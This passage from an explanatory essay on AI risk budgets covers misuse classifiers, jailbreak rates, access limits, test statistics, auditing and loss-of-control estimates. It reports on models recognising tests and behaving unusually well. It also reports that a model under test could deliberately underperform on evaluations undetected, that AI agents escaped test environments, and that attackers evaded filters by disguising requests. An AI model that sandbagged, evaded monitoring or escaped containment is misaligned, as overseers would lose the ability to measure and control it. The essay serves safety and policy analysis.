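The calculations so far assume that identity checks halve the harm that gets past the classifiers. But a criminal skilled enough to disguise a request may also know where to buy a stolen identity. Suppose the checks stop nobody whom the classifiers miss. The $38 million set then leaves $96 million of cyber harm and $30 million of accident harm, and the total of $126 million exceeds the cap. Even all four measures together leave $106.8 million, which is still over the cap. The developer would have spent $20 million on identity checks for nothing and would have to find another measure or restrict its products.

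Partial overlap is more likely than complete overlap, and of the two cheapest sets, the $38 million one can tolerate much more of it. That set meets the cap as long as identity checks stop at least 27% of the cyber harm that gets past the classifiers. The $36 million set meets it only if they stop at least 48%, which is close to the 50% the developer assumed. The extra $2 million therefore also protects against a mistaken estimate, which may be a better reason to spend it than the average harm it removes.

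Developers can test for some kinds of overlap. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) compared three classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges in which testers had tried to get weapons-related information from a model. Two were separate language models, and the third was a "linear probe", a simple formula applied to the internal activity of the model being protected. The two language models tended to rate the same exchanges as suspicious, while the probe's ratings agreed less with theirs. Combining the probe with the larger language model stopped more attacks than combining the two language models, and the probe takes almost no computation to run.

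Measures can also make each other more effective. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the company's first classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. If each attempt is independent, a criminal who can try 50 times still has about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once, but if the company bans him after ten attempts, his chance is only 36%. Without classifiers, the ban would be nearly useless, because the first attempt would usually work. A fixed multiplier for each measure leaves out this effect as well as the overlap between measures.

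### What misuse classifiers cost

Developers rarely publish figures on the drawbacks of AI safety measures, but Anthropic has done so for several generations of classifiers against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. The first generation, from early 2025, added 23.7% to the computing needed to run a model and raised the refusal rate for harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points.

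Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic then tried to make the classifiers use less computing and harder to evade. The older design checked requests and answers separately, so attackers could tell the model to call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings" and get an answer that looked harmless on its own. A new "exchange classifier" checked the answer together with the request. It was more robust but needed 50% more computing than the older design.

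To reduce computing costs, the researchers put a small classifier in front of a larger one. The small one screened all traffic and passed about 10% of it to the larger one. In the final version, the probe did the first screening and passed on about 5.5%. Many false alarms were acceptable at the first stage because a flag there led to a second check instead of a refusal.

| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per million attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
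|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 100 | 19 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 9 | 0.038% |
| Two language models in sequence | 28 | 9 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then language model | 3.5 | 5 | 0.050% |

Anthropic estimates that the final system adds about 1% to the computing needed for its Claude Opus 4 model. If the $12 million classifiers in the example had a 23.7% overhead, a version with a 1% overhead would cost about $500,000. Caputo and colleagues hoped a risk budget would encourage this kind of fall in cost, but here it happened without a risk budget.

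The improvement in safety is less certain than the saving. Testers made about 198,000 attempts on the final system and found one serious weakness. That result is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1 to 28 per million, a range that includes the older design's rate of 19. Cunningham and colleagues also report that expert testers outside the main programme found universal jailbreaks for the version with two language models. Universal jailbreaks work on most dangerous questions in a field.

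The multiplier that a risk budget needs depends on how many criminals would search for a weakness, how long they would persist and what they could do with the answers, so it can't be calculated from the rate at which testers find weaknesses alone. Some jailbreaks also make a model worse at its task. Claude Opus 4's score on graduate-level science questions fell from 74% to 49% under one attack that split up and disguised the questions, and to 32% under another. A criminal who got past the classifiers this way would get poorer help, so counting every successful jailbreak as a complete failure of the safeguards would overstate the harm.

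### Limiting who can use the model

A developer can also reduce risk by restricting access. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, propose an exposure multiplier, s, for each way of releasing a model:

expected harm under a release condition = s × expected harm under public access

Public access through the developer's own servers has a multiplier of 1. The multiplier for other conditions has five parts:

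s = A × C × T × D + L

Exposure is A × C × T × D + L, where A is the attackers' access to the model, C is how much of its ability they can use, T is how much they can do with it in a given time, D is the chance that the developer fails to detect them, and L is leakage, for example through theft of the model. Suppose the first four are 0.1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, which multiply to 1%, and leakage adds another 1%, for a total exposure of 2%. Perfect detection would only cut this to 1%, so the developer would have to spend money on security to reduce it further.

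Anterola and colleagues apply this to cyberattacks with a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to a limited group in April 2026. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a corporate network in six out of ten tries. The researchers start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, divide that among ten types of attack, and assume how many extra attacks of each type the model would enable. For phishing, they assume 16 million extra attempts, a 12% success rate and $10,000 of harm per success, which gives $19.2 billion. The extra harm from all ten types adds up to $67.9 billion a year if the model is open to the public.

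| Release condition | Exposure multiplier | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Public access | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers only | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| Internal use only | About 0 | Under $0.01 billion |

The multipliers vary within a row because some attackers are harder to keep out. An amateur fraudster would rarely pass a customer check, but a state could set up a front company to pass it.

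To keep the added harm under $1 billion a year, the developer would have to reduce effective exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access ($1 billion ÷ $67.9 billion), or to about 0.7% for a limit of $500 million. A filter that removed 95% of the harm would still leave $3.4 billion a year.

Anterola and colleagues warn that their inputs are illustrative and need independent validation before anyone uses them for release decisions. They had no source for the exposure multipliers. The $500 billion baseline could plausibly be as low as $100 billion, which would raise the 1.5% target to about 7%, or as high as $1 trillion, which would lower it to about 0.7%. If the true multipliers for vetted customers were a little over three times the assumed ones, the vetted-customer condition would also exceed $1 billion. The comparison with $1 billion is also loose, because California's law uses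 that figure for a single incident, whereas most of the $67.9 billion comes from a huge number of small crimes.

The model also omits effects that would lower or raise the estimate. It doesn't count AI's help to defenders. If defensive AI prevented half of the added harm from the less skilled attackers, the total would fall to $43.1 billion. The model counts only the extra attacks and assumes that existing criminals are no more successful than before. If AI raised the success rate of existing phishing attempts from 10% to 12%, that would add another $16 billion.

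Even with the lowest baseline, the figure for public access is $13.6 billion, which exceeds $1 billion. That conclusion is more robust than the 1.5%, but it still depends on assumptions about how many extra attacks there would be and how many would succeed. The calculation is most useful for showing a developer what it would have to prove about its customer checks, monitoring and security before claiming that vetted access was safe enough.

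In June 2026 Anthropic combined filters with restricted access by releasing one underlying model in two forms. The public got Claude Fable 5, with classifiers that send requests in risky fields to an older model. A small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies got Claude Mythos 5, without the cyber restrictions.

### Safeguards against catastrophes

For some of the worst harms, the only available estimates of what safeguards would achieve come from experts. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 experienced forecasters to estimate the yearly chance, in 2028, of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people.

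The median specialist estimated the chance at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. The median estimate fell to about 0.4% if the models also had safeguards and screening of synthetic DNA orders was compulsory.

On these figures, AI would add 1.2 percentage points of risk, or at least 1,200 expected deaths a year, and the two measures together would remove more than 90% of that. But an AI developer controls only its own model's safeguards. Companies that sell DNA would do the screening, and governments would have to require it. If a developer counted the whole reduction before governments acted, it would record far less risk than it was creating.

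The estimates can also change with new evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, reports that most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates for 2028 after seeing a randomised trial of how much language models help people with laboratory work. Forecasters with strong track records had predicted the trial's results better than the specialists in biosecurity and virology had, which is a reason not to rely on the specialists' figures alone.

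Experts in a broader survey were less optimistic about safeguards. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 AI experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of risk over the next five years. The survey defined a catastrophe as harm such as more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. The experts put the chance of a catastrophe from AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks at 21% if companies and governments carried on as before, and at 12% if they made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risk. For dangerous AI capabilities in general, the figures were 21.5% and 12%.

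Saeri and colleagues deliberately left those efforts undefined, so each expert may have imagined a different set of measures. They also caution that the percentages summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. Taken at face value, a 12% chance over five years is about 2.5% a year, and 2.5% of $100 billion is $2.5 billion a year. If one developer were responsible for even a tenth of that, its share would exceed the $100 million cap in the example.

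Measures that are worth their cost may therefore not be enough to meet a strict limit. Caputo and colleagues similarly conclude that if attackers can remove or get around mitigations, a highly capable system might stay in the unacceptable tier whatever its developer does. They argue that nobody should deploy such a system until the safeguards are harder to defeat.

### Costs that the budget leaves out

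The prices in the example cover only what the developer pays. A developer that minimises its own spending can overlook the costs to users. If the permission limits prevented customers' agents from doing $5 million of useful work a year, the full cost of the limits would be $11 million instead of $6 million. The limits would still be worth adopting because they remove $30 million of expected harm, but a broad filter that blocks a whole field of research might not be.

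Averages can hide these losses because a few users bear most of them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that Anthropic's first-generation classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of questions on a relatively easy chemistry test but 26% on a graduate-level one.

Fable 5 had the same problem on a larger scale. Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, but they diverted most requests about biology and chemistry. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, reports that when the testing company Vals AI counted refusals as failures, the model's overall score barely changed, from 75.14% to 74.92%. Its score on graduate-level science questions fell from 93% to 56%.

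Anthropic released Fable 5 without more precise biology classifiers because waiting for them would have delayed the model by weeks or months, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026). The company's update cut diversions of biology requests by about 85%, but the model still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development. Biologists therefore went without most of the model's help for two months, and some for longer, so that everyone else could have it sooner. A budget that records only expected harm and safety spending can't show whether that was a good trade.

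Some safety measures also weaken others. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced a new classifier after researchers at Amazon found a way around the model's cyber safeguards. The classifier blocked the technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless coding and debugging. Anthropic's cyber classifiers deliberately block ambiguous requests, including searches for software flaws that a defender might want to fix. If a flaw goes unfixed as a result, criminals can still exploit it, perhaps with another company's model.

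Developers may also have to choose between making safeguards visible and keeping false alarms low. Fable 5 launched with hidden safeguards that limited its help with developing frontier AI. Anthropic said that visible safeguards take longer to make robust because people can probe them for weaknesses, while hidden ones can be narrower and cause few false alarms (quoted in Willison, 2026). After researchers complained, the company told Fortune (2026) that it had made "the wrong tradeoff". It made the safeguards visible and warned that users might see more false alarms as a result.

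Safeguards can make risk harder to estimate. Anthropic began keeping all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, then declined to run its verified tests because it would have had to hand over its secret questions. Other evaluators couldn't fully measure the underlying model's capabilities because the safety classifiers diverted or refused so many tasks.

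## Checking that a system stays within its budget

Nobody can observe expected harm directly. The developer in the example bought classifiers and identity checks on the assumption that together they cut cyber harm by 80%. It can instead observe its model's test scores, the share of jailbreaks that succeed, and the attacks that come to light, so it needs rules that connect those measurements to its budget.

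### Paired indicator rules

In these rules, Campos and colleagues pair each level of a key risk indicator with a required level of a key control indicator. Their fictional Cybench rule requires security level 3, on a scale of how hard a model is to steal, for a model that scores 60%, to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1%.

Any two of these numbers determine the third. Suppose analysts estimate that a model scoring 60% would bring a 5% yearly chance of such damage without safeguards. Its safeguards must then prevent 80% of the risk. If a model scoring 80% would bring a 10% chance, its safeguards must prevent 90%. A developer whose best safeguards prevent only 80% would have to stop at the less capable model.

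A rule can easily leave a gap. For example, protecting a model from theft doesn't stop a criminal from opening an account and jailbreaking it. Campos and colleagues want separate control indicators for containment, such as a security level, and for deployment, such as the number of jailbroken conversations per month. They also want indicators for "assurance processes", which provide evidence that a model able to cause serious harm won't do so. One candidate is the percentage of a neural network's components that researchers can accurately reverse-engineer. In early 2025, Campos and colleagues knew of no assurance process that gave strong guarantees for large language models.

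### What a clean test result proves

Suppose a rule requires a model to give harmful answers to fewer than one in a million dangerous requests. Testers send n requests and see no failures. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of this clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 95% confidence, the testers can rule out any rate that would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they can't rule out is given by

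(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A thousand clean trials therefore show only that the rate is below about 3 in 1,000. Showing a rate below one in a million takes about three million clean trials, or 4.7 million if one of them fails. Higher confidence takes more trials still. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), a study of rare mistakes on simple maths problems, gives an upper bound of 5.3 in a million after a million trials without a failure, which corresponds to 99.5% confidence.

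To compare a failure rate with a budget, the developer needs the number of requests. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) calculates expected failures by multiplying the number of requests by the failure rate, which works if conditions stay fixed. With a million dangerous requests a day, a rate of one in a million means about 365 harmful answers a year. If each caused $100,000 of harm on average, they would use $36.5 million of the developer's $60 million share for cyber misuse. The count also depends on what testers call a failure. The same study compares a strict definition, which includes only harmful answers, with a broader one that adds any other answer that wasn't a refusal, and a still broader one that also adds gibberish.

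In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait 114 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argue in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that someone who has watched a program run for 1,000 hours without failing, and has no other evidence about it, should give only even odds that it will run for another 1,000 without failing. A good record with similar products provides limited additional assurance. If all five products built with a method have succeeded, and there is no other evidence, the chance that the sixth will succeed is 6/7, or about 86%. Repairs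 also weaken the earlier evidence, because they can introduce new faults. AI developers face the same problem when they keep updating their models.

AI developers have an advantage over aircraft makers because they can run a huge number of short conversations at once. Three million trials at one cent each would cost $30,000. But if each trial were a long agent task that cost $50, the same test would cost $150 million, so the systems that can do the most without supervision are the most expensive to test.

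The 3/n rule also assumes that graders catch every failure. If they miss half, the bound doubles to 6/n. Three million slight variations on a few hundred prompts don't count as three million independent trials. The tests also have to resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini warned that engineers had no way to predict a program's reliability in one setting from its reliability in another.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

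Developers can learn more from a small test by measuring how close each prompt came to causing a failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) did this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study led by Anthropic, using prompts that asked for instructions for making dangerous chemicals and biological substances. A prompt that the model refuses once might still succeed one time in 10,000. The researchers calculated each prompt's probability of success, mostly from the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers, and then looked at how the highest probability grew as they added prompts.

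They found that it usually followed a regular pattern:

−ln p(n) ≈ C × n^(−k)

where p(n) is the success probability of the most effective of n prompts, and C and k are constants that they estimated from the ten highest probabilities in the test. As an invented example, suppose the best of 100 prompts works 0.01% of the time and the best of 1,000 works 0.1% of the time. The left-hand side has fallen by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If it falls by another quarter with each further tenfold increase, the best of 100,000 prompts will work about 2% of the time. The developer would learn this without having seen a single harmful answer.

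When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings for this kind of forecast, the method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. Such forecasts can help decide whether to investigate further, but they are less useful for checking a budget, because a tenfold error could make a system that uses its whole share of the budget appear to use only a tenth. They also checked forecasts only up to about a thousand times the size of the test, whereas deployed models receive billions of requests a day.

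The forecasts assume that future prompts will come from the same source as the test prompts. But attackers change their approach when it fails, and customers put models to new uses. Jones and colleagues left both problems for later work. A forecast based on amateurs' jailbreaks could be accurate for amateurs but far too low for a professional who studies the model for a month.

### When a model recognises a test

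Relying on clean trials or forecasts means assuming that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reported in 2025 that Anthropic's model showed awareness of being tested about 13% of the time. According to the system card, the safety report Anthropic published with Sonnet 4.5, the model generally behaved "unusually well" after showing this awareness.

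The problem was worse for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator with early access, found signs of test awareness in 41.1% of samples when the model reasoned at length, according to the news site Forkast. Transformer reported that Apollo did not consider low rates of misbehaviour in its tests to be substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment. OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publishing it to state that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

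If the model recognised the test in a random 41% of trials and behaved perfectly in those, only the other 59% would be informative. The bound would rise from 3/n to about 5/n, and testers could make up for that with more trials. But recognition is unlikely to be random. An invitation to disable a company's security logs looks more like a test than a request to fix a spreadsheet does, so a model might recognise nearly all the tests of its most dangerous behaviour, in which case more trials of the same kind wouldn't help.

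Test awareness can also affect risk indicators. When OpenAI's testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations undetected. A model that did this unprompted could score 50% on a hacking test when its true ability was 70%, and a rule that required stronger security at 60% would never take effect. OpenAI notes that the Astra results come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It also found Astra less likely than its predecessor to violate security restrictions.

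OpenAI has tried to make tests harder for models to recognise by building them from real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, its researchers had new models respond to past users' conversations and counted the misbehaviour. The models showed signs of test awareness about as often as in ordinary use. OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations across several GPT-5 models and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that the method was right 92% of the time about whether a problem would become more or less common.

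Checking a budget requires knowing the size of a change as well as its direction. Even if all 1.3 million conversations had tested one model and produced no failures, they would have shown only that the failure rate was below about 2.3 in a million. Past conversations also can't include uses that only a more capable model makes possible.

### Comparing predictions with recorded harm

Analysts can back-test a risk model by comparing its predictions with what happens later. Murray and colleagues argue that if a model predicts AI will multiply damage by ten and the yearly damage figures don't change, analysts know to review the model. A prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to prove wrong.

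Events in autumn 2026 were an early test of their cyber estimates. In November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026). Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026) reports that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. At that pace, October's total would be about 1,600, more than eight times the spring level.

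The cyber study predicted a much smaller change. Its estimate for ransomware against small companies less than doubled between the AI of 2025 and an AI that had mastered both benchmarks. But the Japanese figures are numbers of reports, not dollar amounts, and they cover every kind of unauthorised access, while the study's scenario covers one narrow kind of attack. A single flaw in widely used software could also produce hundreds of reports in a fortnight. The comparison is a reason to re-examine the estimates, but it can't show how wrong they are.

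The study's simulated experts had expected little increase in the number of attempts per attacker. The British agency described the new attacks as familiar in kind but faster, cheaper and more persistent. That suggests a larger increase, though only a count of attempts could confirm it.

Analysts also have to work out how much of any rise is due to AI. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, identifies several obstacles. Public databases of software vulnerabilities typically don't record whether AI played a part, even when other sources confirm that it did. Damage estimates for cyberattacks vary widely between sources. And as criminals adopt AI for routine work, fewer attacks will happen without it, making it harder to estimate how much damage criminals would have done without AI.

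Uplift studies can fill part of this gap. A company can measure how much a model helps novice hackers with one step of an attack and compare the result with the risk model's estimate for that step. Jackson and colleagues call this partial validation. For example, such a study can test whether AI raises the chance of breaking into a network from 50% to 68%, but not whether AI will attract 25 new gangs.

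Back-testing is too slow for catastrophes. If a developer keeps to a limit of a 1% chance of disaster per year, the chance of ten years without a disaster is 90%. If the yearly chance is really 5%, it is still 60%. A decade without a disaster would therefore hardly help a regulator tell whether a developer had kept to its limit.

### Revising the estimate after release

A developer may be within its budget on the day of release and exceed it later. The $38 million set of safeguards in the earlier example left $78 million of expected harm a year, below the cap of $100 million. The $78 million estimate was based on classifiers that let through 40% of cyber harm. If attackers found a jailbreak that raised this to 60%, cyber harm would rise from $48 million to $72 million a year, and the total to $102 million.

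The regulator's counting method would then determine whether the developer had broken its limit. If the jailbreak appeared halfway through the year, the expected harm for the whole year would be $90 million, and cyber misuse would come to exactly its $60 million share. If the cap applied to the current yearly rate, the developer would exceed it immediately. A cap on the current rate is safer, because a yearly total would let a developer with low expected harm early in the year leave a known weakness unfixed for months afterward.

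New attackers and tools change other parts of the calculation. If the number of gangs rises by half and nothing else changes, the harm rises by half. A finished model can also become more capable when someone connects it to better software. Campos and colleagues therefore recommend repeating tests at fixed intervals, as well as whenever a developer has used substantially more computing power for training. They also recommend that developers watch for signs outside the company, such as wider use of language models in cybercrime.

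Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop disagreed about how often to update a risk model, but they generally thought that important new evidence should prompt an update regardless of the schedule. Examples include the release of a much more capable model, a new kind of attack, or proof that an assumption was wrong. They also wanted analysts to keep a list of the assumptions behind each number, with the evidence for each, so that when a new jailbreak appeared, the analysts would know which estimates to redo.

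Anthropic publicly made one such revision in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, raising its assessment of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It cited greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. The company was right to let incidents change an assessment that tests alone might have left in place, but a change from one verbal label to another can't be entered in a risk budget.

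### Who checks the developer

As the earlier example showed, a developer can save money by lowering its risk estimate instead of its risk. It can often do this without lying, by choosing a narrower definition of failure, easier prompts or a more favourable baseline. It can also repeat a test and report only a passing result. If a model's true failure rate is one in a million, it has only a 5% chance of completing three million trials without a failure. A developer that ran this test ten times would have a 40% chance of passing at least once. Regulators could prevent this by requiring developers to register every test in advance and report all the results.

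Jackson and colleagues expect commercial and geopolitical pressure to push risk estimates down, and warn that an international panel might also be susceptible. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which works by consensus, has faced pressure from governments that preferred low estimates. Some workshop participants thought that developers should produce at least the basic risk model, since they know their systems best, and that independent evaluators should then challenge it. An organisation that sells services to a developer should not also audit that developer. Insurers are another possible check, since they lose money when they underestimate a risk.

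A company that discloses a danger before it has a fix may face lawsuits and bad publicity, so the workshop participants suggested legal protection for disclosures made in good faith. They also pointed to NASA's confidential system for reporting aviation safety problems, which began because companies hesitated to share such information directly with their regulator.

To recalculate a developer's risk, an auditor would need the assumptions in its risk model, records of how people use its products, and access to the models it uses internally. Outside evaluators have only part of this. Apollo tested Astra before release, and METR tested Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. But OpenAI acknowledges that the need to protect users' privacy generally prevents outsiders from seeing real conversations, which are often the best evidence of how a model behaves. Outsiders therefore depend mostly on artificial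 tests, which models are most likely to recognise as tests.

European regulators have stronger powers. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself, restrict their sale, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models*, August 2026). The Commission could use these powers to check a company's estimates, but it is less clear whether the powers extend to models still in development. After AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their test environments, the Commission reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers such testing (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks*, October 2026). If they are right, the Commission could not enforce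 a share of the budget set aside for training and testing.

In the United States, government testing is officially voluntary. A June 2026 executive order set out a framework for giving the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the framework has become a licensing system in practice, since the government has used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. In early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information, so outsiders could not judge what the tests measured.

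Several proposals would make outside testing compulsory. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a law that would require risk assessments and outside tests, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block dangerous training runs. A draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress was weaker in some respects. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026), evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Without licences or some other check on quality, a developer free to choose its own evaluator could pick a lenient one. Jackson and colleagues list assigning evaluators to developers at random as a possible remedy.

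## Whether the estimates are good enough for advanced AI

An auditor can catch a developer that deliberately understates its risk, but even an honest estimate can be badly wrong if nobody understands the hazard well enough. Critics give several reasons to expect this with advanced AI, and each reason has at least a partial answer.

### Hazards missing from the list

Engineers estimate the risk of a reactor accident by first listing the ways the plant could fail. Jackson and colleagues, writing in September 2026, argue that this method doesn't carry over to general-purpose AI, which people use in open-ended settings and which can fail in new ways. Adding up only the listed scenarios therefore gives a lower bound on the total risk. There is also no objective test of when a list is long enough. Coverage is partial even in cybersecurity, which has standard catalogues of attacks.

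Company policies add little to the list. Stelling and colleagues gave all twelve companies between 0% and 10% for their efforts to find previously unknown risks. Most of the companies monitor two to four areas of risk, and only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% for explaining what they had left out. Cohere excluded models that act autonomously or copy themselves because it considered research on the likelihood of these dangers immature. Immature research is a good reason to give a wide range, but leaving the risk out has the same effect on a total as estimating it at zero.

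Anthropic's March 2025 policy similarly left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because the company considered it too poorly understood. Collman, Rogero and Brewer object in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that only a claim such as "the risk is below X%" could justify the omission. They want companies to estimate the risk from hazards nobody has thought of and include it in the total. They also describe how oil companies investigate accidents and near misses to find undocumented risks.

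A developer could begin with its own incident records. Suppose 5 of its last 25 incidents had causes missing from its list. If unlisted causes also produce a fifth of the harm, the developer should raise its estimate of harm by a quarter. This correction is sensible for everyday failures, but it is of little use for estimating catastrophic harm, since none of the 25 incidents was a catastrophe. It also understates the danger from attackers, who look for whatever the developer has overlooked.

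### When the risk model is wrong

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg raised a different problem in *Probing the Improbable* (2008), which examined safety reports on particle-physics experiments. A risk assessment gives the probability of a disaster on the condition that its main argument is correct. The full probability has to include the chance that it isn't:

P(harm) = P(harm | model right) × P(model right) + P(harm | model wrong) × P(model wrong)

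Suppose a risk model puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a million. There is a 1% chance that the model is wrong, and if it is, the real chance is one in a thousand. Then

(0.000001 × 0.99) + (0.001 × 0.01) ≈ 0.000011,

or about eleven in a million. Ten of the eleven come from the possibility of a mistake. Refining the model's inputs would hardly help, because even if the model gave a figure of one in a billion, the full probability would still be about ten in a million.

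Assuming a 1% chance of a serious mistake isn't pessimistic. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) cites research that found flawed statistical results in one in ten articles in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*. Many of those flaws may have been too small to change a conclusion, but the articles had at least passed expert review in established fields.

The result of this reasoning depends on how dangerous the activity would be if the model were wrong. Some critics replied that the reasoning would prohibit everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is safe, but nobody has a reason to put the danger from a pencil at one in a thousand. Ord and his co-authors also considered the chance that their own argument was flawed. Even if there were a 90% chance that people should take the original estimate at face value, the combined figure in this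 example would be (0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × 11) = 2 in a million, still double the original.

A risk model can also overestimate a risk, but an estimate of one in a million can be too high by at most one in a million, while it can be too low by far more.

Model error matters much less when the estimate is high. Suppose a developer's model has a 20% chance of being wrong, and the true yearly risk is 1% if it is. Accounting for this would raise an estimate of 0.01% to about 0.21%, roughly twenty times as much. It would lower an estimate of 5% to 4.2%, which would rarely change a decision. Model error is therefore most serious for very small limits, such as aviation's one in a billion, which people usually want for catastrophes.

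Ord and his co-authors recommend looking for predictions that could show an argument is flawed, and think that methods for catching flaws could often cut the chance of error by several orders of magnitude. Analysts can test parts of a cyber-risk model against past data, but they can't do this for a model of human extinction.

### Loss of control

Loss of control has no earlier rate to start from, and its worst outcome may be the death of everyone. Suppose a developer makes these estimates for one year:

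| Outcome | Probability | Deaths | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local accident | 1 in 100 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Major disaster | 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | 10 |
| Human extinction | 1 in a million | 8 billion | 8,000 |

Extinction contributes more than 99.8% of the expected deaths. If its true probability were one in 100 million, the total would fall from about 8,010 to about 90. The developer can compare only its accident estimates with records, and improving those would hardly change the total.

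Philosophers call an extreme version of this Pascal's mugging. If a tiny probability of a big enough disaster can outweigh everything else, anyone can block any project by describing a worse disaster. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay comparing AI with the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, answers that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are very far from tiny. That answers the objection, but setting a risk budget also requires knowing which of the claimed probabilities is right.

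A regulator can at least stop a guess about extinction from dominating the total risk estimate by leaving extinction out of it and setting a separate limit on its probability. Analysts can also estimate narrower events, such as AI agents getting out of test environments. This has already happened, so companies can count how often it does and how quickly staff notice. They have much less evidence about the later steps, such as whether an escaped model could pay for computers, copy itself and resist a coordinated attempt to shut it down. Making escapes ten times rarer would cut the risk tenfold only if the remaining escapes were no more dangerous, and they might well involve more capable models.

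Researchers haven't settled on what those later steps are. Jackson and colleagues know of no shared catalogue of steps for loss of control like the one cyber analysts use to break down an attack. Anterola and colleagues concluded in July 2026 that analysts could not yet model how harm would follow if AI automated AI research, because such automation would be unprecedented. They expect it to make loss of control more likely, so this gap affects one of the largest risks a developer would have to budget for.

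### Harms without a common unit

A single risk budget has to measure every harm in the same unit, but many of the harms people fear from AI have no obvious price. The survey by Saeri and colleagues used one severity scale for different kinds of harm. In the version published by MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the "catastrophic" level includes a worldwide collapse of democracy, a global breakdown of truth and trust, and more than a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these may not be equally bad. They suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

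Even deaths and dollars, the easiest harms to count, have no agreed exchange rate. Several definitions of an AI disaster give a number of deaths and an alternative amount of damage. Dividing one by the other shows how differently they treat a life:

| Definition | Deaths | Damage | Damage per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic harm in Saeri and colleagues' survey | 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 |
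| A threshold on a dashboard of AI forecasts | 100,000 | $220 billion | $2.2 million |
| Catastrophic risk in California's SB 53 | 50 | $1 billion | $20 million |
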